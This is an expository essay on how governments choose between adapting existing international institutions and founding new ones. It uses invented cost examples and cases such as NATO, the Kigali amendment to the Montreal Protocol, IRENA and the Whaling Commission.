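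Monitoring means checking that members do what they promised. A body that already has inspectors or collects reports can often extend this work to a new problem, while a new treaty body has to recruit and train people first. Members of an informal body mostly watch one another, which costs little but lets some cheating go unnoticed, and this harms the members who comply.

A government loses autonomy when rules or votes can oblige it to do something it dislikes. Members that use or select a body have already accepted its voting rule, but each issue they bring to it puts more of their policy under that rule. A treaty amendment or a new treaty can bind them further. Informal bodies limit autonomy the least, which is much of their appeal. According to Keohane, governments value their autonomy so highly that they can seldom agree to found an institution with real authority over them.

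While governments negotiate a treaty and wait for it to take effect, nobody manages the problem. They can use an existing body within days, but treaties take much longer. Negotiations on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea began in 1973, governments adopted the text in 1982, and it came into force in 1994. Such delays matter most for problems that change quickly, since the text may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

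### How the time horizon changes the choice

A simple formula combines these costs:

value = (years in operation × net yearly benefit) − founding cost

Bargaining and ratification make up the founding cost. Staff, monitoring and lost autonomy reduce the yearly benefit. Delay leaves fewer years of operation, so a body that takes four years to set up operates for only six of the first ten.

Suppose a government has three options. Adapting an existing body costs 5, takes a year and then yields 4 a year. Founding a new treaty body costs 15, takes four years and then yields 7 a year. Starting an informal body costs 1 and yields 2.5 a year from the start. The numbers are invented, and the yields are gains over leaving things as they are.

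| Horizon | Adapt an existing body | Found a treaty body | Start an informal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11 | −8 | 11.5 |
| 10 years | 31 | 27 | 24 |
| 20 years | 71 | 97 | 49 |

The informal body is narrowly the best choice over five years, adaptation over ten and the treaty body over twenty. The rows differ only in how far ahead the government looks. Adaptation becomes the best choice after about five years and four months, and the treaty body after about eleven years and four months. A minister who expects to leave office in four years and a civil servant planning for the next generation could therefore agree on every cost and benefit and still recommend different institutions.

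Uncertainty about the future has much the same effect as a shorter horizon. Governments usually value distant benefits less than immediate ones, since the problem may disappear or the institution may fail. If they value each year's benefits about a tenth less than those of the year before, the twenty-year totals fall to roughly 25 for adaptation, 22 for the treaty body and 20 for the informal one. Adaptation then has the highest total even over twenty years. The treaty body's total falls most because its benefits start latest.

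Longer delays have a similar effect. If ratification delays the treaty body by another four years, its value over twenty years falls from 97 to 69, just below the 71 for adaptation. This helps explain why a government that believes a treaty would work best may still not propose one.

A government can also combine two options by starting the informal body at once, running it for the four years that the treaty takes, and then closing it. The informal body adds 9 (four years at 2.5, less the founding cost of 1), which raises the treaty option to 36 over ten years and 106 over twenty. The combination overtakes adaptation alone after a little over eight years. This assumes that the informal body doesn't reduce the pressure for a treaty. Vabulas and Snidal think that it sometimes does, and that some governments set up informal bodies to keep others from founding stronger ones.

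### Low-cost institutions

In the example, creating an institution can be either the cheapest option or the most expensive, depending on what governments create. Abbott and Faude object on this basis to the view that governments found new institutions only as a last resort. They use the term "low-cost institutions" for informal intergovernmental organizations, networks of national regulators, and partnerships between governments and private groups.

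Creating a body generally costs more than reforming one if the new body needs a treaty. When governments can create a body without a treaty, however, doing so may cost less than amending an existing treaty, and governments that compare costs will create new bodies more often. Informal bodies also carry less risk. Members lose little if one fails and they let it lapse, so they can try one before they know whether it will work. Abbott and Faude conclude that low-cost institutions make the existing order less resistant to change.

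Their second reason is that informal bodies bypass legislatures, so the ministers, officials and private groups who set them up may prefer one even when a treaty would serve the country better. If so, the growth in informal bodies is weaker evidence for the cost argument than it looks, because some of them exist for their founders' convenience.

Low-cost institutions can do a lot. The Basel Committee brings together banking supervisors to write standards that have no legal force, though it expects national authorities to adopt them in ways that suit their own systems. The Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments, reschedules or reduces the debts of countries that can't pay. The Nuclear Suppliers Group issues guidelines on nuclear exports, and its members meet every year in full session and more often in smaller groups.

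Vabulas and Snidal expect governments to choose informal bodies over formal ones when they want speed, flexibility, vague terms or weak enforcement. Governments also use informal bodies alongside formal ones when they are unsure what other governments want or how the problem will develop. They can look for a common position at low risk and then have a formal organization carry it out.

The features that make these bodies cheap also make them weak. A promise is believable when a government would lose a lot by breaking it, and a body that is easy to leave adds little to that loss. Suppose a government could gain 3 by breaking a rule. It will comply if it would lose 5 in benefits elsewhere in a treaty organization, but not if it risks only a cool reception at the next meeting of an informal club, a loss of perhaps 1. Keohane describes a government whose nut and bolt makers want import quotas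 that GATT forbids. It may refuse them because it fears for its semiconductor exports, which also depend on GATT. Members of an informal body that deals with only one issue have no comparable benefits at risk.

Members of an informal group can sign a binding treaty among themselves, but Vabulas and Snidal note that all the parties then have to renegotiate whenever it needs revision, because the group has no legal procedure for making small changes. Members avoid the work of setting up an organization but have to negotiate repeatedly later. A body that takes on more work also tends to need more structure. The Basel Committee now has a permanent secretariat and does some research of its own, so it may no longer be as cheap to run as it was in its early years.

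Agreements that are easy to make and leave can be unstable, as Keohane suggested long before informal bodies became common. He drew on critics of Coase who had shown that bargaining without transaction costs may never settle when there are more than two parties. Suppose any two of three governments can sign a deal worth 9 and can change partners without penalty. The first two agree to take 4.5 each. The third then offers the first 5 and keeps 4. The second now has nothing, so it makes a better offer to one of the others, and this can go on forever. If a government lost 5 by leaving a signed deal, the first deal would hold, because even an offer of the whole 9 would leave the first government with only 4. Some penalty for leaving is therefore useful, and a forum that governments can enter and leave freely may produce many announcements but few lasting agreements.

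### Difficulties with the cost argument

Researchers can count meeting days and budgets, but they have no agreed way to measure lost autonomy or the political effort behind a ratification vote. If they infer these costs from the choice a government made, they could explain any choice that way. They therefore need estimates made before the decision, such as a finance ministry's forecast of what a new secretariat would cost.

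Keohane acknowledged a related weakness in his account, which explains institutions by their effects. An institution may have useful effects that had nothing to do with why governments founded it, and its usefulness doesn't show that another institution wouldn't have done better. Economists can argue that surviving firms are probably efficient because wasteful ones go bankrupt, but Keohane points out that states rarely disappear, however badly they choose. His explanation therefore works only if officials foresaw the benefits when they founded the institution, which historians can check only in some cases.

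Adapting an institution can also take longer than creating one. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture set up a shared pool of crop varieties that plant breeders can use if they share the benefits. Governments negotiated it for about seven years and adopted it in 2001. Its members later tried to improve the pool, but in 2025, after 12 years of talks, they still could not agree on how, according to InforMEA's *IISD summary reports*, a collection of meeting summaries on a UN website about environmental treaties. The members decide by consensus, so a few governments that are content with the present terms can block changes.

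If near-unanimity raises the cost of adaptation from 5 to 12 and the delay from one year to six, the formula gives adaptation a value of 4 over ten years and 44 over twenty. The informal body is then the best option up to about nine years and the treaty body after that, so adaptation is not the best choice over any horizon. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, likewise expect dissatisfied governments to consider other bodies, old or new, when they find reform blocked. They also acknowledge that Keohane's earlier account of institutions as a way to cooperate at lower cost does not fit easily with the fragmented arrangements that now exist on many issues.

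Overlapping bodies can reinforce each other and offer a way around deadlock, as Vabulas and Snidal recognize, but their rules may conflict and their staffs may compete for money and influence. Vabulas and Snidal expect less of this competition from informal bodies, which have few staff. Their rules can still conflict, however. Adding an eleventh body to an issue that already has ten creates ten more pairs of bodies whose rules may conflict, and each government has to send people to one more set of meetings.

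The founders of a new body have little reason to count these costs, because many of them fall on others. Suppose the informal body in the example brings its founders 2.5 a year but costs other governments 3 a year in confusion and duplicated work. The founders will still create it, although governments as a whole would be better off without it. Like Coase's paint factory, the founders impose costs on others, who would have to negotiate with them to stop it, and that negotiation has transaction costs too.

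## Past investment and what can be reused

A new institution is expensive partly because its founders have to rebuild what an older one already has, such as trained staff and a settled way of reaching decisions. Governments have a good reason to keep an existing institution if it can still do things they would otherwise have to pay for again. The amount they have already spent on it is not a good reason, since that money is gone whatever they choose. People often refer to both arguments as the problem of sunk costs.

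### Sunk money and usable capacity

Suppose some governments have spent 100 on a body whose inspectors check one kind of weapon, and they now want to limit a second kind. Adapting the body would cost 10. A new body would cost 30, with 10 for the founding talks and 20 for recruiting and training inspectors. The new body would have better rules, so it would yield benefits worth 45, compared with 35 for the adapted one.

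If the current inspectors can check the second weapon, adapting the old body is worth 25 and founding a new one is worth 15. Subtracting the 100 already spent gives −75 and −85, so adapting is still better by 10. If the inspectors cannot check the second weapon, the old body has to spend another 20 on new inspectors, and adapting it is worth only 5. The governments then do better to found a new body, even though they have spent 100 on the old one.

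| Old body's inspectors | Adapt the old body | Found a new body |
|---|---|---|
| can check the second weapon but will not move | 25 | 15 |
| cannot check the second weapon | 5 | 15 |
| can check the second weapon and will move | 25 | 35 |

In the last row the new body hires the old inspectors and saves the 20. Reusable capacity therefore favors the old institution only if that capacity is hard to move. The UN easily took over the League of Nations' palace, furniture and archives. Dijkstra and Debre (2022) conclude in *The Death of Major International Organizations* that governments took on the work of negotiating a new body because they wanted a fresh start and because the Soviet Union was hostile to the League, which had expelled it in 1939.

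### Why NATO outlived the Cold War

NATO survived the end of the Soviet threat, although many scholars had expected it to break up. In *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, Wallander (2000) argues that sunk costs cannot fully explain its survival, because the Warsaw Pact had them too and ended in 1991. Her explanation relies on asset specificity, an idea from the economics of firms that describes how closely an investment is tied to one relationship, place or purpose. The more specific an asset is, the better it does its original job and the more value it loses when that job changes. American naval bases in the western Pacific are fairly specific, for example, while aircraft carriers are more general because they can be sent wherever they are needed.

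Wallander defines an institution's assets as its norms, rules and procedures. She distinguishes deliberate threats, which call for deterrence and defense, from instability and mistrust, which call for reassurance, mediation and limits on what each state does alone. NATO had specific assets for both kinds of problem, as well as general assets.

| Class | NATO's assets during the Cold War | What happened to them by 1999 |
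|---|---|---|
| General | the North Atlantic Council and its civilian staff; habits of consultation; the integrated military command; forces that can operate together; logistics and air defense; shared infrastructure | members kept them and opened some to non-members |
| Specific to the Soviet threat | the mutual-defense promise in Article 5; plans to escalate to nuclear weapons; large forces stationed forward in West Germany; high readiness | members cut most of them but kept Article 5 and some deterrent forces |
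| Specific to mistrust among members | joint political and military planning; multinational command; a shared defense policy; civilian control of the armed forces | members kept them and extended them to new members and partners |

If Wallander is right, NATO should have turned the first group to new missions, shed the second and built on the third. She says that evidence against her argument would include NATO surviving by giving its anti-Soviet forces new tasks, or failing to use its general assets.

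The second group did shrink. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and NATO removed 80 percent of its deployed theater nuclear weapons. NATO slowly put the general assets to a new use in the former Yugoslavia. In 1992 and 1993 it had practiced only for defending its own members, and many officials were reluctant to do anything else. NATO carried out limited air strikes in Bosnia in 1994 and 1995 and then led the peacekeeping force there, using a command headquarters it already had. Officials told Wallander that the UN lacked the command structure for such a mission.

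Small routines also helped. When the NATO secretary-general's office wants a decision, it circulates a proposal and treats it as agreed unless a member objects. Members have become reluctant to be the one that objects. In 1994 NATO started Partnership for Peace, a program of joint exercises with countries outside the alliance. It had to share technical standards that it had kept secret for forty years, because forces can't exercise together if equipment such as fuel nozzles isn't compatible. Habits like these are much harder to move to another body than physical property such as the League's furniture.

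Wallander concludes that NATO survived because it had served several purposes during the Cold War and had developed assets for each of them. She concedes that inertia and American determination kept the alliance going until about 1993, so her theory explains later events better than the first few years. Her evidence comes largely from interviews with fifteen American officials who had worked on the changes and one outside analyst. The officials are likely to think well of the organization they adapted.

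She also studied only one alliance, as she acknowledges. The Warsaw Pact had a joint command too, but a Soviet officer always headed it, and after the communist governments fell, its other members no longer wanted to act with Moscow. A reusable command is useful only to governments that still want to use it together. The Western European Union, a smaller alliance with little military structure of its own, lasted until 2011, so an alliance can also last a long time without much to reuse.

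Rynning's *The geography of the Atlantic peace* offers a rival explanation, that an enduring geopolitical condition compels the United States to seek a balance of power around the edge of Eurasia. If so, Washington would have kept some alliance in Europe whatever assets it had. Wallander counters the argument from American power by noting that the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe also adapted in the 1990s with little American support. This shows that institutions can adapt without the United States, but not that NATO could have. Later events give Rynning some support. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO again stationed forces near its eastern border and had to rebuild some of the readiness it had given up.

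Wallander's distinction fits the International Refugee Organization, which closed in 1952. It had employed nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 and spent about $400 million in under five years. According to Dijkstra and Debre, its main assets were refugee camps in western Europe, which had little value once the people in them had gone home or settled elsewhere. The camps were too far away to help refugees in other parts of the world. The United States, which paid more than half of the budget, also wanted the organization closed.

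### Moving a climate problem to the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers replaced many of these with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016 the protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut the production and use of HFCs by 80 to 85 percent over about three decades. They chose the ozone treaty over the climate treaties, and then changed it through an amendment that each country had to ratify.

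The members could reuse four things. The first was a fund, in operation since 1991, through which richer countries pay for factories in poorer ones to switch chemicals. Developing countries had reason to trust it because they hold half the seats on the committee that runs it. The second was the treaty's scientific panels, which already assessed the effects of such gases and their substitutes and included engineers from industry. The third was the control schedules, which set a baseline and a series of dated cuts for each group of chemicals and needed only new numbers. Under the new schedules, developed countries began cutting in 2019, China and most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, and India, the Gulf states and a few others have until 2028. The fourth was the treaty officials' decades of experience dealing with the chemical companies and equipment makers concerned, some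 of which had already developed substitutes and supported the cuts.

The climate treaties already covered HFCs but handled them poorly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 grouped them with carbon dioxide and four other types of gas, and each developed country decided which to cut. China and India had no targets under it, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge. Both treaties deal with emissions, which are hard to measure for HFCs because the gases leak from a vast number of air conditioners and refrigerators. The ozone treaty controls what factories make and what countries import, which is far easier to count. Adding a schedule of binding HFC cuts to the climate treaties would have meant rebuilding most of the ozone treaty's system, in talks where governments already disagreed about much else.

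In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed using the ozone treaty for HFCs, but states disputed the choice for seven years. India, China and others objected that gases harmless to the ozone layer belonged under the climate treaties, where rich countries had accepted a larger share of the burden. The separate timetables and the promise of money from the fund met much of this objection. Reusable capacity was therefore only part of the reason states chose the ozone treaty. The treaty had also helped to create the problem, which gave its members a reason to deal with it, and in 2013 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to use the treaty for HFCs.

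Kigali also shows how governments can write off past spending while keeping the capacity it built. The fund had earlier helped companies switch from ozone-destroying gases to HFCs. In 2016 the members decided that those companies could apply for money again to switch away from HFCs, even though this meant replacing factory conversions the fund had already supported.

The ozone treaty's assets were specific, unlike NATO's consultation procedures, which could serve many kinds of mission. Schedules of cuts suit gases that have substitutes and are made by a limited number of factories, but they would be of little use for the carbon dioxide from farms, cars and power stations. They suited the new problem because it happened to resemble the old one. Wallander's theory allows for this, since she expects states to keep specific assets that fit their current problems.

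### Habit, staff and organizations that do little

Organizations can also survive for reasons that have little to do with their usefulness. Officials who settle for a good-enough option may keep one out of habit, and its staff have jobs to protect. When an organization's original task disappears, its officials may look for another, and friendly member states may help them. Dijkstra and Debre distinguish this kind of adaptation from resistance, in which officials defend an organization that members think is performing badly.

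Staff efforts to preserve an institution can also fail. League of Nations officials wrote a report in 1944 to improve the League's image, but they had few resources and were scattered between Geneva and several other cities. The International Bureau of Education was more successful. When the Second World War stopped its annual conference, it sent books to prisoners of war, more than 600,000 in total, and paid for some of this by issuing postage stamps. It later joined UNESCO.

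Organizations with large staffs have rarely disappeared. Dijkstra and Debre find that 10 percent of major organizations, judged by staff, institutions or membership, have died, compared with 33 percent of the rest. These figures can't show whether organizations survived because officials fought for their jobs or because members valued the staff's expertise, since a large staff has both jobs to defend and expertise to offer. Successful organizations also tend to hire more people, so a large staff may partly be a result of success.

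International organizations can survive while doing very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) classed about 52 percent of a sample of international economic organizations since 1950 as alive, 10 percent as dead and 38 percent as "zombies", which still exist but make little progress toward their goals. Organizations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and act with some independence.

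Keeping a zombie organization can be worthwhile. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, points out that a dormant organization keeps its legal authority, its records and a way of bringing members together at fairly low cost. If maintaining it costs 1 a year and founding a replacement would cost 30, maintaining it is cheaper as long as its members expect to need it within thirty years. The World Bank is one of her cases of recovery. Governments created it to finance reconstruction after the war, but the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for Europe, largely took over that task. In the 1950s the Bank made a narrow range of loans for infrastructure and energy. In the 1960s its president, George Woods, turned it into a development institution with a large research program.

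The European organization that ran the Marshall Plan lost its purpose when the money ran down. Its members kept meeting in the late 1950s, although they produced less and less, and this gave them a place to negotiate its conversion into the OECD. Nobody can tell from the minutes of unproductive meetings whether members are keeping a useful option open or just failing to close the organization. Gray notes that the two cases need different remedies, because extra staff cannot help an organization whose members don't want it to act.

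### How many organizations have ended

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) studied 561 formal organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) no longer existed. She counts an organization as dead if its members formally ended it or if it showed no activity for more than ten years. Governments replaced 61 with a successor, dissolved 58, merged 40 into other bodies and let 48 become inactive. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired.

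The dead organizations had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within 20 years. That average leaves out the survivors, so it is not the life expectancy of a new organization. Of the 24 organizations in her data that date from before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

About 25 percent of existing international organizations ended in the 1930s and 29 percent in the 1940s, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s and 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. In *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) found that young and small organizations were more likely to end. Between 1939 and 1949, 55 percent of organizations less than ten years old ended, twice the rate for all organizations. Those that ended between 1968 and 1978 had an average of 8 members, while the survivors had 28. Losing one member can end an organization of three but hardly affects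 one of 150. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* similarly reports that one departure may make no difference to an organization's survival, while several raise the risk that it ends.

Security organizations are more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865. When technical organizations do end, governments more often merge or replace them, because they still need postal rules and common measurements. Gowan (2025) infers that the UN's technical agencies will probably do better than its more political bodies, such as the Security Council.

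Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that these data contradict the common claim that international organizations almost never die, and that theorists have overstated how strongly past choices constrain governments. Her total of 218 deaths falls to 117, or 21 percent of the organizations she studied, if successors and mergers count as survival. Dijkstra and Debre use a different list that leaves out most replacements and mergers, and count 140 deaths among 534 organizations, or 26 percent. By either count, at least a fifth of organizations ended without a direct successor.

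The evidence better supports the idea that organizations become more durable with age. In her data, organizations are most likely to end in their first three decades, and the risk levels off at around fifty years. Older organizations have had longer to build up expertise, and other bodies have adjusted to their rules. However, the weakest organizations may end first, which would make the risk fall with age even if no individual organization became safer.

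Death rates are also an indirect measure of stickiness, because some organizations close when their job is done and others survive because they are useful. Neither outcome shows how hard organizations are to close. The relevant cases are organizations that have lost their purpose, so Gray's finding that 38 percent of organizations are zombies is better evidence for stickiness than the 61 percent survival rate.

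### Can assets be classed in advance?

Wallander's classification of assets can become circular if an asset's class is inferred from the outcome, just as thresholds and costs can when they are inferred from a choice. She published it in 2000, after NATO had acted in Bosnia, and the officials she interviewed told her that members had learned from Bosnia how adaptable the military command was. If NATO had failed there, an analyst could easily have classed the same command as an asset built for war with the Soviet Union.

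By 1989 the North Atlantic Council had dealt with quarrels between Greece and Turkey and with disputes over who should pay for what, so an observer could see that it clearly served general purposes. The command had less of a record of general use. It had tied West Germany's forces to those of its allies, but its plans and exercises were mainly for one kind of war, so nobody could be sure it would suit other tasks until the alliance tried it on them.

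Eilstrup-Sangiovanni measured how general an organization's assets were without relying on whether it survived. She reasoned that assets are more general if the organization covers more policy areas and has central procedures for settling disputes, monitoring and enforcement. The results were mixed. Between 1939 and 1949, the organizations that ended were slightly more centralized than the survivors and covered almost as many policy areas. Between 1968 and 1978, the survivors were somewhat more centralized but covered slightly fewer areas. Over the whole period since 1815, broad organizations did survive better. These measures are rough because they count the things an organization does but don't show how easily it could do something new.

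Her case studies include one organization whose flexibility was visible from the start. Seven countries founded the Bank for International Settlements in 1930 to handle Germany's war reparations, but its statutes also gave it the task of helping central banks to cooperate. It concentrated on that task after an agreement in 1932 ended the payments. It survived a call for its liquidation at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, and in 1950 it became the agent for a new European payments system.

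The international commissions that ran the Danube and the Rhine also show how little assets can matter when power shifts. Each had its own vessels, detailed shipping rules and decades of experience, and the Danube commission could even collect tolls and borrow money. Germany declared the Danube commission dissolved in 1940, and after the war the Soviet Union, which controlled the votes of nearly all the countries along the river, refused to restore it. The Rhine remained in Western hands, and its commission still exists.

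Researchers could have judged in 2009, before governments decided how to handle HFCs, which of the ozone treaty's assets would be useful, because the gases, the factories and the treaty's procedures were all known. To make the same judgment about NATO's assets in 1990, they would first have had to guess which problem NATO would need to address.

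## Control over votes, agenda and membership

The Danube commission's ships and expertise mattered little once the Soviet Union controlled most of the votes along the river. Even a capable institution is of little use to a government that cannot get decisions from it. Such a government may pay to found a new body that does much the same work, even though this means giving up staff and procedures that already work.

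### How the rules decide who wins

Suppose three states belong to a body that sets a single policy, such as how strictly to limit pollution, on a scale from 0 to 100. Low wants 20, Middle wants 50 and High wants 80. The current policy is 30, and each state is worse off the further the policy is from the level it wants.

If all three states must agree, policy stays at 30, because Low blocks any rise and the other two block any cut. If two votes are enough, the result depends on who may make proposals. Suppose only one state may make a proposal, and the others can only accept or reject it. If Middle has that right, it proposes 50, and High votes for it. If High has it, it proposes 69, and Middle accepts because Middle prefers anything between 30 and 70 to the current policy. If Low has it, Low keeps the subject off the agenda.

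| Votes needed | Who may propose | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| all three | anyone | 30 |
| two of three | Low | 30 |
| two of three | Middle | 50 |
| two of three | High | 69 |

Unequal votes can also give one member a veto. Major IMF decisions, such as changing how much each member pays in, need 85 percent of the votes. The United States holds about 16 percent, so it can block them on its own.

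Another rule determines what happens when members fail to agree. The Security Council keeps a list of people whose assets governments must freeze because of links to al-Qaida, and a committee of all fifteen Council members decides by consensus who is on it. At first the committee also needed consensus to take a name off, so a single member could keep it on. When Sweden asked in 2002 for the removal of three of its citizens, three permanent members initially blocked the request. In 2011 the Council changed the rule so that when an independent reviewer recommends removal, the name comes off unless the committee agrees by consensus to keep it. Morse and Keohane report that 26 people had left the list through the reviewer's office by 2013, while the committee had turned down three.

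A chair can control the agenda too. At a UN commission on sustainable development in 2007, the European Union wanted renewable energy targets with deadlines. According to Roehrkasten and Westphal (2013), in *IRENA and Germany's Foreign Renewable Energy Policy*, the chair finally offered delegates a take-it-or-leave-it text without targets. The United States and the main group of developing countries accepted it, but the EU refused, and the session ended without a result. Staff also have a quieter influence on the agenda, since they write first drafts and produce the forecasts that members argue about, which is why governments compete over who heads a secretariat.

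Membership determines whose preferences count. If two more states that want 80 joined the body in the example, a majority would favor 80 instead of 50. Something similar happened in the International Whaling Commission, which any state may join, whether or not it hunts whales. The commission had fewer than twenty members in the mid-1970s, and many of the states that joined later opposed whaling. In 1982 it voted to suspend commercial hunting by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, just over the three-quarters majority it needed.

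### When a second body pays

Under unanimity, Low's veto holds policy 20 points from Middle's ideal and 50 points from High's. Middle and High could keep the old body as it is and found another that sets a stricter rule for the two of them. Suppose that founding it is as bad for each of them as having policy 12 points further from its ideal. Middle then gains only if the new policy is less than 8 points from its ideal of 50, because 8 plus 12 equals its current distance of 20. High gains if the new policy is less than 38 points from its ideal of 80, which means any policy above 42. Both therefore gain only if the new policy is between 42 and 58.

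| New policy | Middle's gain after costs | High's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −2 | −2 |
| 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 56 | 2 | 14 |
| 58 | 0 | 16 |
| 60 | −2 | 18 |

High and Middle both gain as the policy rises to 50. Between 50 and 58, each point High gains is a point Middle loses, so they will argue about where in that range to settle. The range of policies both would accept shrinks as the cost of founding rises. If an informal body cost each of them only 2, both would accept any policy between 32 and 68. At a cost of 20, no policy makes Middle better off.

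This arithmetic assumes that the new policy works without Low. Suppose instead that the three states share a river and care about its overall condition, and that Low's factories cause half of the pollution and keep to the old limit of 30. If the founders adopt 50 for their own factories, the average for the river is 40. Each founder gains 10 but has given up 12. To lift the average above 42, they need a rule stricter than 54 for themselves. If Low causes 80 percent of the pollution, they need a rule stricter than 90. If it causes 90 percent, even the strictest rule on the scale brings the average only to 37. The founders' real position is worse, because these figures leave out what the strict rule costs their own industry and the factories that may move to Low.

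When the founders need Low's cooperation, they may do better to pay Low to accept a change in the old body. Raising that body's policy from 30 to 50 makes Low worse off by 20 and Middle and High each better off by 20. If Middle and High pay Low 11 each, Low gains 2 overall and they gain 9 each without founding a new body. This requires a way to exchange policy concessions for money, and taxpayers who will tolerate paying a polluter.

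Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, give the example of German factories that dump chemicals in the Ruhr and harm the Dutch downstream. An agreement that leaves Germany out would be useless. One based on sanctions would be little better, because the polluters would expect to be punished and refuse to join. Payments from the downstream states would offer both sides some benefit.

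In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean vessel carrying Scud-type missiles, but the ship was free to sail two days later because nobody had a legal basis for seizing the cargo. Under the law of the sea, a navy that suspects a ship of carrying illegal weapons generally needs the consent of the state where the ship is registered to board it. In 2003 the United States and ten partners founded the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal group that coordinates the interception of such cargoes. The eleven could agree quickly, but they still needed the consent of countries that register foreign-owned ships, so participants signed boarding agreements with those countries one by one.

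### Institutional capture

Urpelainen and Van de Graaf's *Your Place or Mine?* offers a theory of when states duplicate an institution. A dissatisfied state, the challenger, threatens to found a new institution, and a defender, content with the old one, can offer reforms to prevent it. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf conclude that a second institution appears when both interests opposed to the challenger have captured the existing body and voters or lobbies at home are pressing the challenger hard to abandon the present arrangement.

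In *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance*, Van de Graaf describes an institution as captured when a state, coalition or industry can steer how it distributes benefits and costs, and the other members seem unable to change this. The idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire the regulation they are subject to and shape it for their own benefit. Van de Graaf adds that to create a rival institution, dissatisfied members must be able to do so on their own. The Maldives may dislike the global climate treaties, but it can't set up a rival to them. Members must also believe that a new institution is the best answer, perhaps because earlier attempts at reform have failed.

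In Urpelainen and Van de Graaf's theory, surprisingly, the support a new body can expect from other countries doesn't affect how likely challengers are to found it. They compare this result to models of deterrence, and the reason is probably similar. Greater expected support makes the new body more attractive to its founders, but it also leads the defender to offer larger concessions to prevent its creation, and the two effects can cancel out.

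The theory fits whaling fairly well, although its main case is energy. The whaling countries could not get enough votes to lift the ban, and they faced pressure at home from coastal communities. In 1992 Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands founded the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission, whose members all accept hunting in principle.

### IRENA and the International Energy Agency

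In January 2009, 75 countries signed the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in Bonn. Germany led the effort to create the agency, and Denmark and Spain joined in 2008. All three had helped to found the International Energy Agency (IEA), which had already worked on renewable energy for about three decades. Founders openly promoted IRENA as a counterweight to the IEA, according to Overland and Reischl's *A place in the sun* (2020).

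The three governments wanted an agency that would promote renewable energy everywhere through policy advice, training and help finding money. The IEA admits only OECD members, so most developing countries were outside it, and it had little experience training their officials. Its renewables work was short of staff and funds, and proposals to raise the renewables budget or reform the agency's governance had all failed. The German government also complained that the IEA's analysis concentrated on large power plants and understated what renewables could do.

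Critics of the IEA could point to its forecasts, which had underestimated the growth of wind power. In 1998 it predicted that the world would have 47.7 gigawatts of wind power by 2020, a level the industry reached in 2004. In 2002 it raised the forecast to 104 gigawatts, which the industry passed in 2008. Activists and politicians in the three countries concluded that the agency was lobbying for fossil fuels and nuclear power. The three countries also had a commercial interest in wind power, as seven of the ten largest makers of wind turbines in 2007 were based there.

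IEA officials resisted the plan. William Ramsay, the agency's former deputy head, told Van de Graaf that it had "pushed back IRENA two or three times". The large economies that did not sign in Bonn were the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. Roehrkasten and Westphal found that several IEA members saw no need for a second energy organization, while China and Brazil feared that it would set standards and interfere with their energy policies. Brazil also worried that it would disfavor large dams and biofuels.

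Despite earlier skepticism among them, 26 of the International Energy Agency's 28 members had signed the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) by early 2013. Van de Graaf argues that once IRENA was certain to be created, skeptical governments preferred to influence it from inside. For the Obama administration, joining was also an easy way to distinguish itself from its predecessor on climate.

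The record supports other explanations too. Abel (2015) traces the German initiative mainly to Hermann Scheer, a Social Democratic member of parliament, and to Eurosolar, the lobby group associated with him. Scheer first proposed a solar energy agency in 1990. He wanted it inside the UN and used the International Atomic Energy Agency as his model, arguing that renewables deserved the support that nuclear power already had. His original argument was not mainly about the IEA's failings.

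Roehrkasten and Westphal, who interviewed almost twenty people involved in the founding, give more weight to party politics and to the UN. In 2002 the German coalition promised to work for such an agency, but it then did nothing, partly because the environment minister, a Green, was reluctant to promote an idea so closely tied to a Social Democrat. After the 2005 election the Social Democrats held the environment, development and foreign ministries. When the UN talks failed in 2007, the environment ministry gave up on a worldwide consensus.

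These accounts explain the timing better than capture does. Critics were already dissatisfied with the IEA, but between 2002 and 2007 the ministries changed hands and the UN stopped seeming promising. Capture better explains why the German government, once it acted, pursued a new agency separate from the IEA. Even on that point, the evidence does not match the bargaining that Urpelainen and Van de Graaf describe. A diplomat told Van de Graaf that "a reform of the IEA was never really considered". If so, the challengers were not weighing the defenders' offers when they went ahead, although earlier defeats may have convinced them that asking for reform was pointless.

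### A small club or a wide membership

Founders of a new body can admit only states that agree with them or try to bring in every state. The rational design project included predictions about this choice and about how much control each state keeps. In their closing article, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal compared these predictions with the results of eight case studies by other researchers.

| Prediction | Result in the case studies |
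|---|---|
| Harder enforcement leads to a smaller membership | contradicted in all three cases that tested it |
| More uncertainty about what others want leads to a smaller membership | supported in two cases |
| Sharper conflict over dividing the gains leads to a wider membership | supported in two cases, weakly in a third |
| More members lead to less control for each state | contradicted in the only test, on air transport |
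| Unequal contributions lead to unequal control | weakly supported in one case |
| More uncertainty about future conditions leads to more control for each state | supported in two cases |

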